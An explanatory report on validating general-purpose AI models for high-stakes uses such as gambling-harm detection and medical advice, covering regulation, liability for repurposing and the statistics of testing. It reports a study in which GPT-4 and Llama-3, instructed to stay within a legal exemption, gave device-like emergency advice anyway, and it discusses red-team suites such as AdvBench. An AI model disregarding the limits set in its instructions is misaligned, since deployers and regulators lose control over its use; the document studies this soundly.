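# Validating general-purpose AI models in high-stakes uses, and detecting when they are repurposed

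## What it means to validate an AI model for a high-stakes use

Online gambling operators use software to identify customers who may be coming to harm. In Great Britain, the Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction*, a licence provision, requires operators to monitor customers' activity for signs of harm and to act when they find them. The Commission's *Customer interaction guidance for remote gambling licensees* (2023) adds that an operator's systems must flag those signs in time for staff to step in. A typical system uses the account record (deposits, stakes, session times, perhaps messages to customer support) to give each customer a risk score, which estimates how likely they are to have or develop a gambling problem. A high score might lead to a warning message, a deposit limit or a phone call.

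Before an operator relies on such a score, someone has to check whether it is good enough for the purpose. Engineers call this validation, and they have an established way of doing it for a small program with one job. It is harder when the score comes from a general-purpose model, which could also summarise a contract, answer a patient's question or write an advertisement.

In *Multimodal Generative AI and Foundation Models for Behavioural Health in Online Gambling*, a review that is mostly hopeful about AI, Samsel, Noaeen and colleagues (2025) write that people can repurpose large, versatile models in unforeseen ways, which complicates any effort to certify performance across several domains. For example, an algorithm trained to detect risk "could be co-opted to nudge players toward higher spending". They recommend rigorous oversight and continual monitoring.

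That passage is a warning and names no operator that has done this. It also joins two problems that can occur separately. Versatility makes it hard to say what a test has covered. Co-option can happen without versatility, since even a simple risk score, exported to a spreadsheet, gives a marketing team a list of people who gamble heavily. British operators already have to connect their harm flags to their marketing systems, because a rule in force since February 2023, quoted by the law firm Harris Hagan, requires them to prevent marketing to customers who show strong indicators of harm.

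### Validation, verification and certification

Verifying a system means checking that it meets its written specification. Validating it means gathering evidence that it does what is needed for the people and setting it will operate in. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use.

Suppose a gambling operator orders a model that must use the last thirty days of account data to predict which customers will self-exclude (ask the site to bar them) within ninety days. The specification requires it to find at least three-quarters of them. The vendor tests the model on last year's records, where it finds four-fifths, so it passes verification. But the operator wanted to find people coming to harm, and many of them never ask to be barred. Samsel and colleagues cite an estimate that about 71% of people with problem gambling have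 never sought treatment. If a similar share never self-exclude, the model misses most of the people the operator bought it to find, even though it meets its specification. The vendor could have exposed this fault through validation, for instance by comparing the model's flags with customers' answers to a screening questionnaire for gambling disorder.

A certificate would not necessarily have helped. *Conformity assessment*, an explanatory page from the International Organization for Standardization, describes certification as written assurance by an independent body that a product meets specific requirements. An honest certifier would therefore pass the self-exclusion model if the requirement were to predict self-exclusion.

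The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction between verification and validation. Verifiers can work from the specification alone, but validators must also know the use, the context and the particular requirements of the organisation that will run the system. The outline treats testing as one of several methods for either activity.

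ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, also distinguishes verification from validation by time. Verification can confirm that a claim about results already obtained is true, while validation can confirm that a claim about an intended future use is plausible. The vendor's four-fifths figure describes last year's results, but the claim that the model will protect next year's customers is a forecast, and validation provides the grounds for it.

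Not everyone uses the words this way. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, observed in its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) that textbooks and journals often treated the two words as interchangeable. Samsel and colleagues use "verification" to mean checking a model's individual outputs and explanations, a task they think will daunt public health staff. With *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST was still inviting comments in August 2026 on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification for AI.

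### How engineers assure narrow software

The random number generator behind an online roulette wheel has a very narrow task, and the gambling industry knows how to validate it. The Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards* requires an approved test house to test each new product of this kind before release. The resulting confidence depends on four things.

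The generator has written requirements that its output be unpredictable and statistically random. The FDA guidance treats written requirements as the baseline for everything else and states that no validation can be complete without them.

It also has a bounded set of inputs, so an engineer can list them and say which ones the tests have covered. Aviation takes this furthest. European guidance requires a developer to show complete coverage of an AI component's operational design domain, the defined range of conditions in which it may operate. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) tries to meet this requirement for VerticalCAS, a system for avoiding mid-air collisions. Its method cut the space to be checked by roughly 60% without losing any safety-relevant combination of conditions. Because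 the domain had been defined first, the method could also list the regions still uncovered.

Validation also involves traceability, which means linking each requirement to specific parts of the design and specific tests so that a reviewer can find any requirement that nobody tested. The FDA acknowledges that "a developer cannot test forever" and that most software is too complex to test exhaustively. It therefore asks for a level of confidence in proportion to the danger, rather than proof. That confidence should come from a combination of tests, inspections and analysis, with an independent reviewer where possible.

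Finally, test results apply only to the version tested. The FDA analysed 3,140 medical device recalls from between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 to software failures. In 192 of those (79%), the defect was introduced by a change made after the software's first release. The FDA's rule is therefore that any change, even a small one, reopens the question of whether the software is validated. British gambling regulation is similar. The Gambling Commission expects every change to a game or its random number generator to be recorded with a unique identifier, a classification as major or minor, and the reasons for that classification. Major changes go to an external test house.

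The resulting certificate is modest in scope. GLI, a test house, certified the random number generator of TSG Interactive, an online operator, on the basis of statistical tests and an inspection of the source code. Its *Certificate of Integrity* limits the finding to the software and hardware components GLI examined.

### What a general-purpose model changes

A general-purpose model, or foundation model, is trained on broad data and can do many tasks when given instructions, examples or further training. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such models with fixed-purpose systems, which are built for a single task such as classifying images or recognising voices. An operator could give a large language model a summary of a customer's activity over a month and the customer's messages to support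 staff, and ask it to rate the risk of harm. The same model could write the customer a birthday offer if given a different instruction.

The hardest requirement to meet is a bounded set of inputs. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is practically impossible to describe all the possible inputs to a foundation model systematically, the way car makers describe the conditions in which an automated vehicle may drive. Developers instead use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. A benchmark score is useful for choosing a model, but it doesn't show which kinds of input the benchmark leaves out. In the gambling case, account figures have known ranges, but customers' messages may arrive in any language, with slang, sarcasm or a pasted bank statement.

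Requirements are also harder to write and test against. The firm that trained the model wrote no requirement about gambling harm, and Mock and colleagues point out that the context of use is hard to define when a model has so many possible uses. Regulators face the same difficulty when they ask a manufacturer to state an intended purpose. The operator or its supplier can still write a requirement for the specific application, but must then trace tests to that requirement through a component whose workings nobody can read as they would read source code. According to NIST's outline, formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system has a stated property, is not generally achievable for large models, and their complexity makes it hard to trace individual outputs to a cause.

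It is still possible to keep a version fixed, but it takes some effort. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft specification on verifying and validating AI systems, lists software updates, improved algorithms and new data among the things that can alter a system after deployment. An operator that accesses the model over the internet may not control when these changes happen. The version also includes the model's standing instructions, which an employee can rewrite in a minute.

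There is a good case that validation is less difficult than it looks. Mock and colleagues compare the situation with computer code written by a foundation model. A team using such code would run the same tests as before, and passing them would justify the same confidence. On this view, it is the application that needs testing. Regulators had also dealt with versatile components long before foundation models. In 2002 the FDA noted that off-the-shelf software may have many capabilities when a device maker needs only a few, and it required the maker to show that the software worked for the chosen application. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about machines that act in the physical world. It describes verifying the unrestricted behaviour of a general-purpose model as a "grand challenge", but argues that a system can be trustworthy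 without such verification if other components, which engineers can check independently, constrain what the model can do.

The argument is sound when the question is whether the application does its one job. An operator can test a gambling-harm detector built on a language model much as it would test any other detector, by comparing its flags with what is known about real customers. Samsel and colleagues consider performance "across multiple domains" hard to certify, but an operator with one use in mind doesn't need to certify that. The argument is less useful for dealing with the model's other capabilities. The buyer of a conventional package can often remove or switch off an unneeded feature because it is a separate piece of code. A general-purpose model's unneeded capabilities can be invoked with a single instruction, and the detector's test report doesn't cover them.

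### Who holds which information

A developer trains the general-purpose model. A vendor builds a product on it, here a harm detector, by writing instructions, training the model further and choosing the score at which the product flags a customer. A deployer, here the gambling operator, uses the product. One company may fill more than one of these roles. The affected person is the customer, who may not know that the score exists.

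NIST's outline describes how knowledge is divided along such a chain. The developer understands the model deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will use it. The end user knows the requirements and the context but lacks the developer's technical insight. In the gambling case, the developer knows what went into the training data and when the model last changed. The vendor knows the instructions and the cut-off score. The operator knows its customers, what staff do after a flag, and which other departments receive the scores, but only the customer knows whether their rent is paid.

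Validation needs information from every organisation in the supply chain, and rules and proposals differ on who must assemble it. The FDA holds the device manufacturer responsible, however many suppliers contributed. The Gambling Commission proposed to clarify that operators are responsible for monitoring customers even where a third party provides the system. Barrett and colleagues would have each organisation take on the risk assessments for which it has enough information or ability to act, or substantially more than others in the chain. Making one firm responsible gives a regulator a single firm to question, though that firm may be unable to inspect the model. Dividing the work assigns assessments to the organisations best placed to do them, but a test can be missed if each party assumes that another has done it.

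The value of a validation result also depends on who does the checking. ISO/IEC's vocabulary distinguishes first-party assessment by the provider, second-party assessment by someone with a user's interest in the product, and third-party assessment by a body with neither tie. A vendor's test of its own detector is first-party, and an operator's test before buying is second-party. But the operator's interests differ from the customer's. NIST's example of validation is an organisation checking that a system it is buying meets its business needs. A detector that satisfied the regulator at low cost and rarely bothered profitable customers might meet an operator's business needs very well. A claim that a model "is validated" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which need the model was checked against and whose need it was.

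### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

The result of a validation study can often be summarized in a few numbers. The invented counts below describe a detector applied to 1,000 customers, 50 of whom are coming to harm according to a better source of evidence, such as a clinical interview.

| | Coming to harm | Not coming to harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
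| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 855 out of 950, or 90%. A reader needs both figures because a detector could get perfect sensitivity by flagging everybody, or perfect specificity by flagging nobody. A detector that flagged nobody would be right about 95% of these customers without finding anyone who is coming to harm. Even when both figures are good, there can be many false alarms. Of the 135 customers flagged here, 95 (about 70%) are not coming to harm, because there are so many more of these customers to begin with.

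Both figures depend on the cut-off. If the vendor lowers the score at which the detector raises a flag, the detector will catch more of the 50 but also wrongly flag more of the 950. To compare models without fixing a cut-off, researchers use the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case, with ties counting as half.

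AUC = P(case scores higher) + ½ · P(tie)

Pairing each of the 50 true cases with each of the 950 non-cases makes 47,500 pairs. If the customer coming to harm has the higher score in 41,800 of them, and no pair ties, the AUC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can have a high AUC even when its scores are badly wrong as probabilities. The AUC also doesn't determine where to set the cut-off.

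All three measures also depend on how the vendor defined "coming to harm". If the vendor had counted only customers who later excluded themselves, the measures would describe how well the model predicts self-exclusion. The table also doesn't show what the operator did after the model flagged customers. Its counts would be the same whether the operator had a trained adviser call the 135 flagged customers or offered them free spins.

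## Intended use, and why a general-purpose model strains it

Regulators approve a product for a stated use, which US law calls the intended use and EU law calls the intended purpose. This use determines what validation has to show, and selling the product for another use generally means submitting new evidence. For example, a company can have approval to sell a blood test for monitoring diabetes but not for diagnosing it, because its evidence came from patients who already had the diagnosis.

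Intended use also decides whether a regulator has authority over the product. Under section 201(h) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Article 2(1) of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has a similar list, which includes predicting disease. A gambling risk score is probably not a medical device if its supplier sells it to operators for choosing which customers to telephone, but it probably is one if the supplier offers it to clinics for diagnosing gambling disorder.

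The EU AI Act, which covers far more than medicine, also classifies systems by what they are for. Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a list that includes ranking job applicants, scoring credit and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product requires third-party assessment. Medical devices in MDR class IIa, IIb or III are therefore high-risk under the AI Act as well, according to *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices* (Armoundas and Singh, 2026).

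| | US device law | EU MDR | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term for the stated use | Intended uses (21 CFR 801.4) | Intended purpose (Article 2(12)) | Intended purpose (Article 3(12)) |
| Evidence of it | Company's statements, product design, circumstances of distribution | Label, instructions, promotional material, clinical evaluation | Instructions, promotional material, technical documentation |
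| Foreseeable misuse | No separate statutory test; risk-management standards cover it | Risk analysis must include it (Annex I, section 3) | Article 3(13) defines it; risk analysis must include it (Article 9) |
| Change that calls for a new assessment | Major change in intended use (21 CFR 807.81(a)(3)) | Change affecting safety, performance or conditions of use (Annex IX) | Substantial modification (Articles 3(23) and 43(4)) |

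"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A manufacturer must estimate and address the risk of such use, but doesn't have to make its product suitable for it. A "substantial modification" is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A company can therefore substantially modify a system by changing its intended purpose, even if the code stays the same.

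### What counts as evidence of intent

If a company's own declaration were the only evidence of intent, any company could avoid device regulation by declaring that its product had no medical purpose.

In the US, a product's intended use depends on the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from labels and advertisements, what sales staff tell customers, the product's design, and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. The company's knowledge that people use the product for an unadvertised purpose can also count. But if a device is already approved, the company's knowledge that doctors use it in some other way is not enough on its own to show that the company intends that use.

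EU law gives more weight to the company's own words. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), a competitor argued that BioSemi's system for recording brain activity needed a CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. BioSemi replied that it did not sell the system for medical use. The Court of Justice, applying the directive that preceded the MDR, held that such a product is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose.

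So a disclaimer counts in the EU, but only as one statement among several, including the advertising. Armoundas and Singh discuss OpenAI's disclaimer that ChatGPT is not a medical device. They read both US and EU law as meaning that a disclaimer does not settle the matter if the company promotes the product for diagnosis or treatment, or if the product functions that way. Given the BioSemi ruling, the point about function is better supported in the US than in the EU. As a working rule, they suggest that software that produces or prioritises recommendations for a particular patient is typically a device, while software that organises information for a person who can check it independently typically is not.

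The app Health Tracker: BP Monitor is an easy case. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) examines the app, which had an estimated five million or more downloads on Google's app store by June 2024. It showed first-time users a notice that it was no substitute for professional advice, then let them spend credits on questions to an "AI Doctor", a GPT-4 chatbot presented as a cardiologist, an internist or another specialist.

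The researchers posed as patients in three conversations, and two physicians assessed the chatbot's answers. In one conversation, the patient reported chest pain, breathlessness and nausea just after a long flight, which can be signs of a blood clot in the lung. The chatbot suggested jet lag and recommended rest, fluids and light exercise. In another, the patient reported chest pain that grew worse on the stairs, and the chatbot advised booking an appointment with a cardiologist when it should have advised seeking immediate help. Three conversations can't establish an error rate, but the app's legal status doesn't depend on one. Freyer and colleagues conclude that it qualifies as a medical device because it claims a medical purpose. Neither it nor any of the 15 other health apps they list was approved as a medical device in the EU or the US.

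### The difficulty, premise by premise

A regulator can identify the purpose of a product presented as a doctor, but the general-purpose model underneath it has no such identifiable purpose.

1. Approval requires a stated use.
2. Risk analysis starts from that use.
3. A general-purpose model has no stated use, or has so many that stating them excludes almost nothing.
4. So a regulator must either assess the model without reference to a use, or assess each product built on it separately.

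The first premise follows from the statutes. For the second, *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) traces the procedure under the MDR. The manufacturer of software that looks for lung cancer in X-rays first specifies the disease, patients, users and setting. It then lists how the product could cause harm, estimates how likely and severe each harm is, adds safeguards, and checks after launch that the estimates still hold. If it describes the use wrongly, it will over- or underestimate the risks at every later stage.

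Onitiu and colleagues argue that language models disrupt this procedure even when the manufacturer has stated a use. They imagine a lung-cancer tool built on a language model. The manufacturer intends it to help general practitioners decide on referrals for patients aged 40 to 85 with common symptoms of lung cancer, and excludes emergency care. Two doctors each upload an X-ray. One asks for a report on suspected cancer, and the other asks the tool to rule out a lung abscess. The tool answers both, and so distinguishes among several lung diseases that the manufacturer never included in its risk analysis. They propose that manufacturers first identify the users, prompts and hazards that could plausibly arise, then derive from them an intended use that the evidence can support.

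Legally, the second doctor has misused the tool, and manufacturers must already plan for foreseeable misuse. A conventional classifier for lung cancer returns a cancer score whatever the doctor wants to know, so a manufacturer can list the few ways to misuse it. But a tool that accepts free text will attempt almost any question about the image, so the list of foreseeable misuses grows to include much of respiratory medicine. The manufacturer can shorten the list by restricting what users may ask.

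### Assessing the model or the product

Regulators can assess a model without specifying a use, and the EU does so in part. The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, and Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why rules of this kind can't replace an assessment for a particular use. The same model may write children's stories, draft contracts and screen tenants, and these uses share hardly any risks. They do share technical properties, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it, but these are poor proxies for harm, so rules based on them cover many uses and address the risks of each only superficially.

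Tests of the model alone have a similar weakness. There is no single task to measure, so an evaluator has to pick a general capability, such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues point out that the link between that capability and a real job is often tenuous.

They conclude that regulators should target uses and impacts. This is the main objection to the four-step argument, because it implies that one of the two options in the argument's last line is simply how regulation ought to work. On this view, a general-purpose model is like steel, which nobody certifies for every purpose. Regulators instead assess the bridge or the scalpel made from it.

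The FDA describes a similar approach in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026. The agency stresses that the paper is neither draft guidance nor a change of policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's client alert, the paper makes clear that the manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model. Under the proposed method, as Lenz (2026) describes it in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the FDA would judge the product that users see against its intended use and ask for more evidence as the risk rises. Risk would depend on what the software does, from supplying information to acting without supervision, and on the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The manufacturer would test the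 product on standard sets of questions and then, where needed, confirm the results in clinical conditions, for example by running it silently alongside ordinary care.

Lenz also finds that the paper doesn't explain how a manufacturer should write design requirements for software whose outputs vary, though the criteria for passing a test should come from those requirements.

The comparison with steel is imperfect because a manufacturer can test steel for itself, whereas a device maker that rents access to another company's model depends on that company for information and stability. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that the underlying model can influence what the product refuses to answer, which content policies apply and which version is running. The FDA has suggested a voluntary "master file" as a partial remedy. A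 model developer would give the agency information about its model, and device makers could, with permission, refer to that file in their own applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorise the model for any use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

Assessing the product instead of the model works when the product has a defined job. It works much less well for a general chatbot whose terms of service rule out medical use. Suppose a user describes her symptoms to one and asks what is wrong, and the chatbot names a likely disease and a drug. Assessing the product doesn't help here, because the product is nearly as general as the model and the company has stated no medical use to assess it for.

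Current law gives no clear answer about such a chatbot. Under the US test, the FDA could point to the chatbot's design, and to the company's knowledge that people consult it about their health, as evidence that it is a medical device. Under the MDR, the company could point to its own materials as evidence that it isn't, provided its marketing doesn't contradict them. According to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026), a model is likely to be a device if the company intends it to inform decisions such as diagnosis and treatment, but may not be if the company intends it to give general health information. A single conversation can move from one use to the other in two messages. Covington notes that the FDA's paper does not address which functions make a generative AI product a device. The chatbot's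 status depends on that question, and until a regulator answers it, nobody has to validate the chatbot for medical use.

### Whether an instruction can keep a model out of medicine

The company could try to avoid regulation by instructing its model to stay within unregulated uses. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested this with GPT-4 and Llama-3 in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*.

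They relied on an exemption in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under it, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets several conditions, including that it is for health professionals and lets them review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't have to depend on it. The FDA guidance in force at the time of the study treated advice on time-critical decisions as outside the exemption, because a clinician in an emergency has no time for such a review.

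The researchers told the models to comply with the guidance, then asked them about clinical scenarios in preventive care and emergencies. In the version published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, the models' final answers on preventive care stayed within the exemption. In the emergency scenarios, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama-3's gave device-like support, such as a specific diagnosis or treatment.

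Those percentages describe two models that are well out of date, and newer models may follow such an instruction more reliably. "Device-like" is a legal description, not a measure of harm. The researchers judged the advice to be clinically appropriate, and a bystander at an overdose is better off with correct advice than with a refusal. Still, the result undermines the idea that a company can define a model's use by writing it down, because both models had the boundary in their instructions and crossed it when the situation seemed to call for it.

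### Prof. Valmed, a certified product built on a general model

Europe already has an example of product-level approval in Prof. Valmed, a subscription chatbot that answers health professionals' questions about diagnosis and treatment. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (Fraser, 2026), in 2025 it became the first tool based on a large language model to obtain a class IIb CE mark. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way.

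The certificate covers the product, which combines a model from the GPT-4 family with a curated database of guidelines, regulators' documents and clinical studies. The software uses retrieval-augmented generation, meaning that it looks up relevant passages and the model composes an answer from them. Class IIb is the second-highest risk class in the MDR and, under Rule 11, applies to software that informs decisions which could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health. At this level, a manufacturer can't certify its own product and needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated for that purpose.

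The manufacturer has not published the tests behind the certificate, so Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026) ran their own in *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*. In June 2025 they asked 130 questions based on American Academy of Neurology guidelines, four times each. Half the questions were about factual knowledge and half about clinical cases. Two raters marked the answers, and a third settled disagreements.

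Prof. Valmed answered 76.2% of the questions correctly. Another 14.6% of its answers were inaccurate and 6.9% were wrong, a category that included potentially dangerous answers. It refused to answer the remaining three questions (2.3%), all about diagnosing brain death. The researchers compared these results with earlier ones for 16 other models and configurations on the same questions. The certified product did significantly better than eight of them, mostly models that answered without looking anything up. It did significantly worse than one, a commercial reasoning model restricted to searching two neurology websites. The differences from the other seven were not statistically significant.

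In *Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology*, Kremer, Langballe and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. They gave the three systems 60 written cases of rare rheumatic diseases and conditions that resemble them, and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. OpenEvidence is a free medical search tool that also relies on retrieval.

| | Correct diagnosis ranked first | Correct diagnosis in top five | Total score |
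|---|---|---|---|
| Prof. Valmed | 23.3% | 51.7% | 212 |
| ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 26.7% | 58.3% | 226 |
| OpenEvidence | 35.0% | 56.7% | 221 |

The total score gives two points for each correct diagnosis and one for each plausible one. Accuracy differed significantly across the three systems overall, but no two systems differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Sixty cases may be too few to detect small differences. Prof. Valmed frequently cited sources that seemed unrelated to the case, often drug information sheets.

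Prof. Valmed did better in a smaller comparison. *Education Research* used exam questions on multiple sclerosis to compare it with GPT-4o and with a version of GPT-4o that had access to the course's teaching material. Some of the staff who wrote the questions had also helped to write that material, which should have favoured the customised version. Prof. Valmed still scored highest, according to Kirschner and colleagues, but its lead was not statistically significant.

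On this evidence, certification did not make Prof. Valmed more accurate than uncertified tools, and neither research team thinks it was supposed to. Kremer and colleagues say certification is meant to ensure safe and reliable use through risk management, traceability and quality control, even if benchmark scores are slightly lower as a result. The three refusals may be an example, since the tool's refusal to answer questions about brain death appears to be a deliberate limit. No other system in the neurology comparison declined to answer, and Kirschner and colleagues suggest that the refusals may reflect safety measures connected with the CE mark.

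It's harder to tell whether these studies tested the product within its certified use. Its stated purpose, answering health professionals' questions about diagnosis and treatment, meets the legal requirement to state one but covers most of medicine. The certification tests are unpublished, so a neurologist can't find out whether they included any neurology. Both studies also used previously published questions or cases, so any of the systems may have been trained on some of them, and real performance could be lower. Prof. Valmed shows that a regulator's procedure can accommodate a product built on a general-purpose model, but the problem in the third premise remains because a use this broad excludes very little.

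### Who is responsible when a deployer changes the purpose

So far the company that sells the product has been the one stating the use. But a general-purpose system lets its customers choose a new use without asking anyone, and Article 25 of the AI Act deals with that. A deployer, distributor, importer or other third party legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it does any of the following:

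- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

Mills (2026) writes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that deployers who white-label, substantially modify or repurpose a system into a high-risk use take on the provider's obligations.

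Suppose a hospital licenses a chatbot to draft letters to patients. A manager then writes new instructions so that the chatbot ranks people arriving at the emergency department by urgency. Emergency triage is on the Annex III list, so the hospital is now the provider of a high-risk system. Although the hospital did not train the model and cannot inspect it, it must analyse the risks, compile technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment.

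Under Article 25(2), the original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate with the hospital by supplying information and reasonable technical access. If it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one, however, it doesn't have to hand over the documentation. Such a disclaimer can leave the hospital responsible for the triage system, which is still high-risk, without the documents it needs to assess it. The hospital would still have some claim on the developer of the underlying model, because Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them information about the models' capabilities and limitations.

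The duties that come with high-risk status are not yet in force. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Parliament and the Council postponed them in 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. By October 2026, only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared. The MDR has a similar rule that already applies. Under Article 16, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations.

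American law treats the user more leniently. Section 1006 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act leaves doctors free to use a legally marketed device for conditions outside its approval. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have lobbied the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is true of the model's inner workings, but less true of a use that the hospital invented, which the maker may never hear about. The FDA has not chosen between these positions. RAPS's *GenAI* report counts more than 500 comments on the agency's discussion paper, with widely varying advice.

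Article 25 would do little about the gambling operator in the running example. Its rule on a changed purpose applies only when the new use is high-risk, and Annex III mentions neither detecting gambling harm nor marketing to gamblers. An operator that used a harm detector's scores to choose whom to send bonus offers would have changed the system's purpose without becoming its provider under the Act. Even if the detector had originally been certified as a medical device for screening patients, the new use would need no device approval, because marketing is not a medical purpose.

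## How far a test result reaches: samples, rare failures and changed systems

Testers can check a system for the use a company has stated, but no test covers every case that will arise. The hypothetical harm detector described earlier flagged 40 of the 50 customers who were coming to harm. A different 50 would probably have given a slightly different figure, and the 95% confidence interval for 40 out of 50 runs from about 67% to 89%. If a vendor reports 80% sensitivity from a test of this size, the operator may be buying a detector that finds two-thirds of the customers coming to harm, or one that finds nearly nine-tenths.

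Even that range applies to the operator's customers only under four conditions:

- The operator runs the same system that the vendor tested.
- The test cases are a random sample from the population the system will meet in use.
- The cases are independent, so that each one adds new information.
- The scoring is correct, so that every failure counts as a failure.

### What a test with no failures shows

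Sampling error matters most for failures that should almost never happen. Suppose the operator also uses a language model to answer customers' messages, and the model must never offer a bonus to someone who has asked for help to stop gambling. If a tester tries n such conversations and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be above zero, but the tester can calculate a plausible upper limit.

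Let p be the probability that the model fails on a random case. It passes one case with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the tester rules out any p that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

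p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 300 cases can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a test of this size would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. The 95% isn't the probability that the model is safe, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

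To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one of n cases fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 47,000 cases to support the same claim.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied this reasoning to eight public test suites for language models. AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, can at best support an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. The largest suite has 2,100 prompts and can support a bound of 0.14%, so none of the eight could show that a failure occurs less than once in 1,000 cases. However, seven of them are large enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, which takes 299 cases without a failure.

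Testers can also search for failures instead of sampling at random. Kaur imagines a team of attackers who would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If this team runs one campaign and cannot break a model, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 random prompts that produced no failures, when testers are deciding whether the model fails once in 1,000 cases or once in 2,000. One campaign could therefore replace a lot of random testing, but only if the team's success rates are known. A laboratory could estimate the team's success rate on unsafe models by having it attack a model known to have the fault. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never report the resulting rate.

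### Why versatility weakens the bound

Suppose a general-purpose model passes all 3,000 test cases, spread evenly over 20 uses such as answering questions about withdrawals, summarising complaints and rating the risk of harm. Pooling the cases gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

That bound applies to the average failure rate across the 20 uses. An operator that wants the model for only one use needs the rate for that use, and an average of 0.1% is compatible with a rate of 2% in one use and no failures in the other 19. Each use has only 150 cases, so its own bound is 3/150, or 2%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that in drug safety, the rule of three can likewise give separate limits for age and gender subgroups of patients.

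The bound is weaker still if the operator needs it to hold for all 20 uses at once. If the true failure rate were 2% in every use, the chance that at least one use would pass all 150 of its test cases would be roughly 64%. To keep the overall risk of such a misleading result at 5%, the tester can allow each use only a twentieth of that risk, or 0.25%. Since ln 0.0025 is about −6, the bound for each use becomes 6/150, or 4%.

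The table shows how many faultless cases a tester needs in total.

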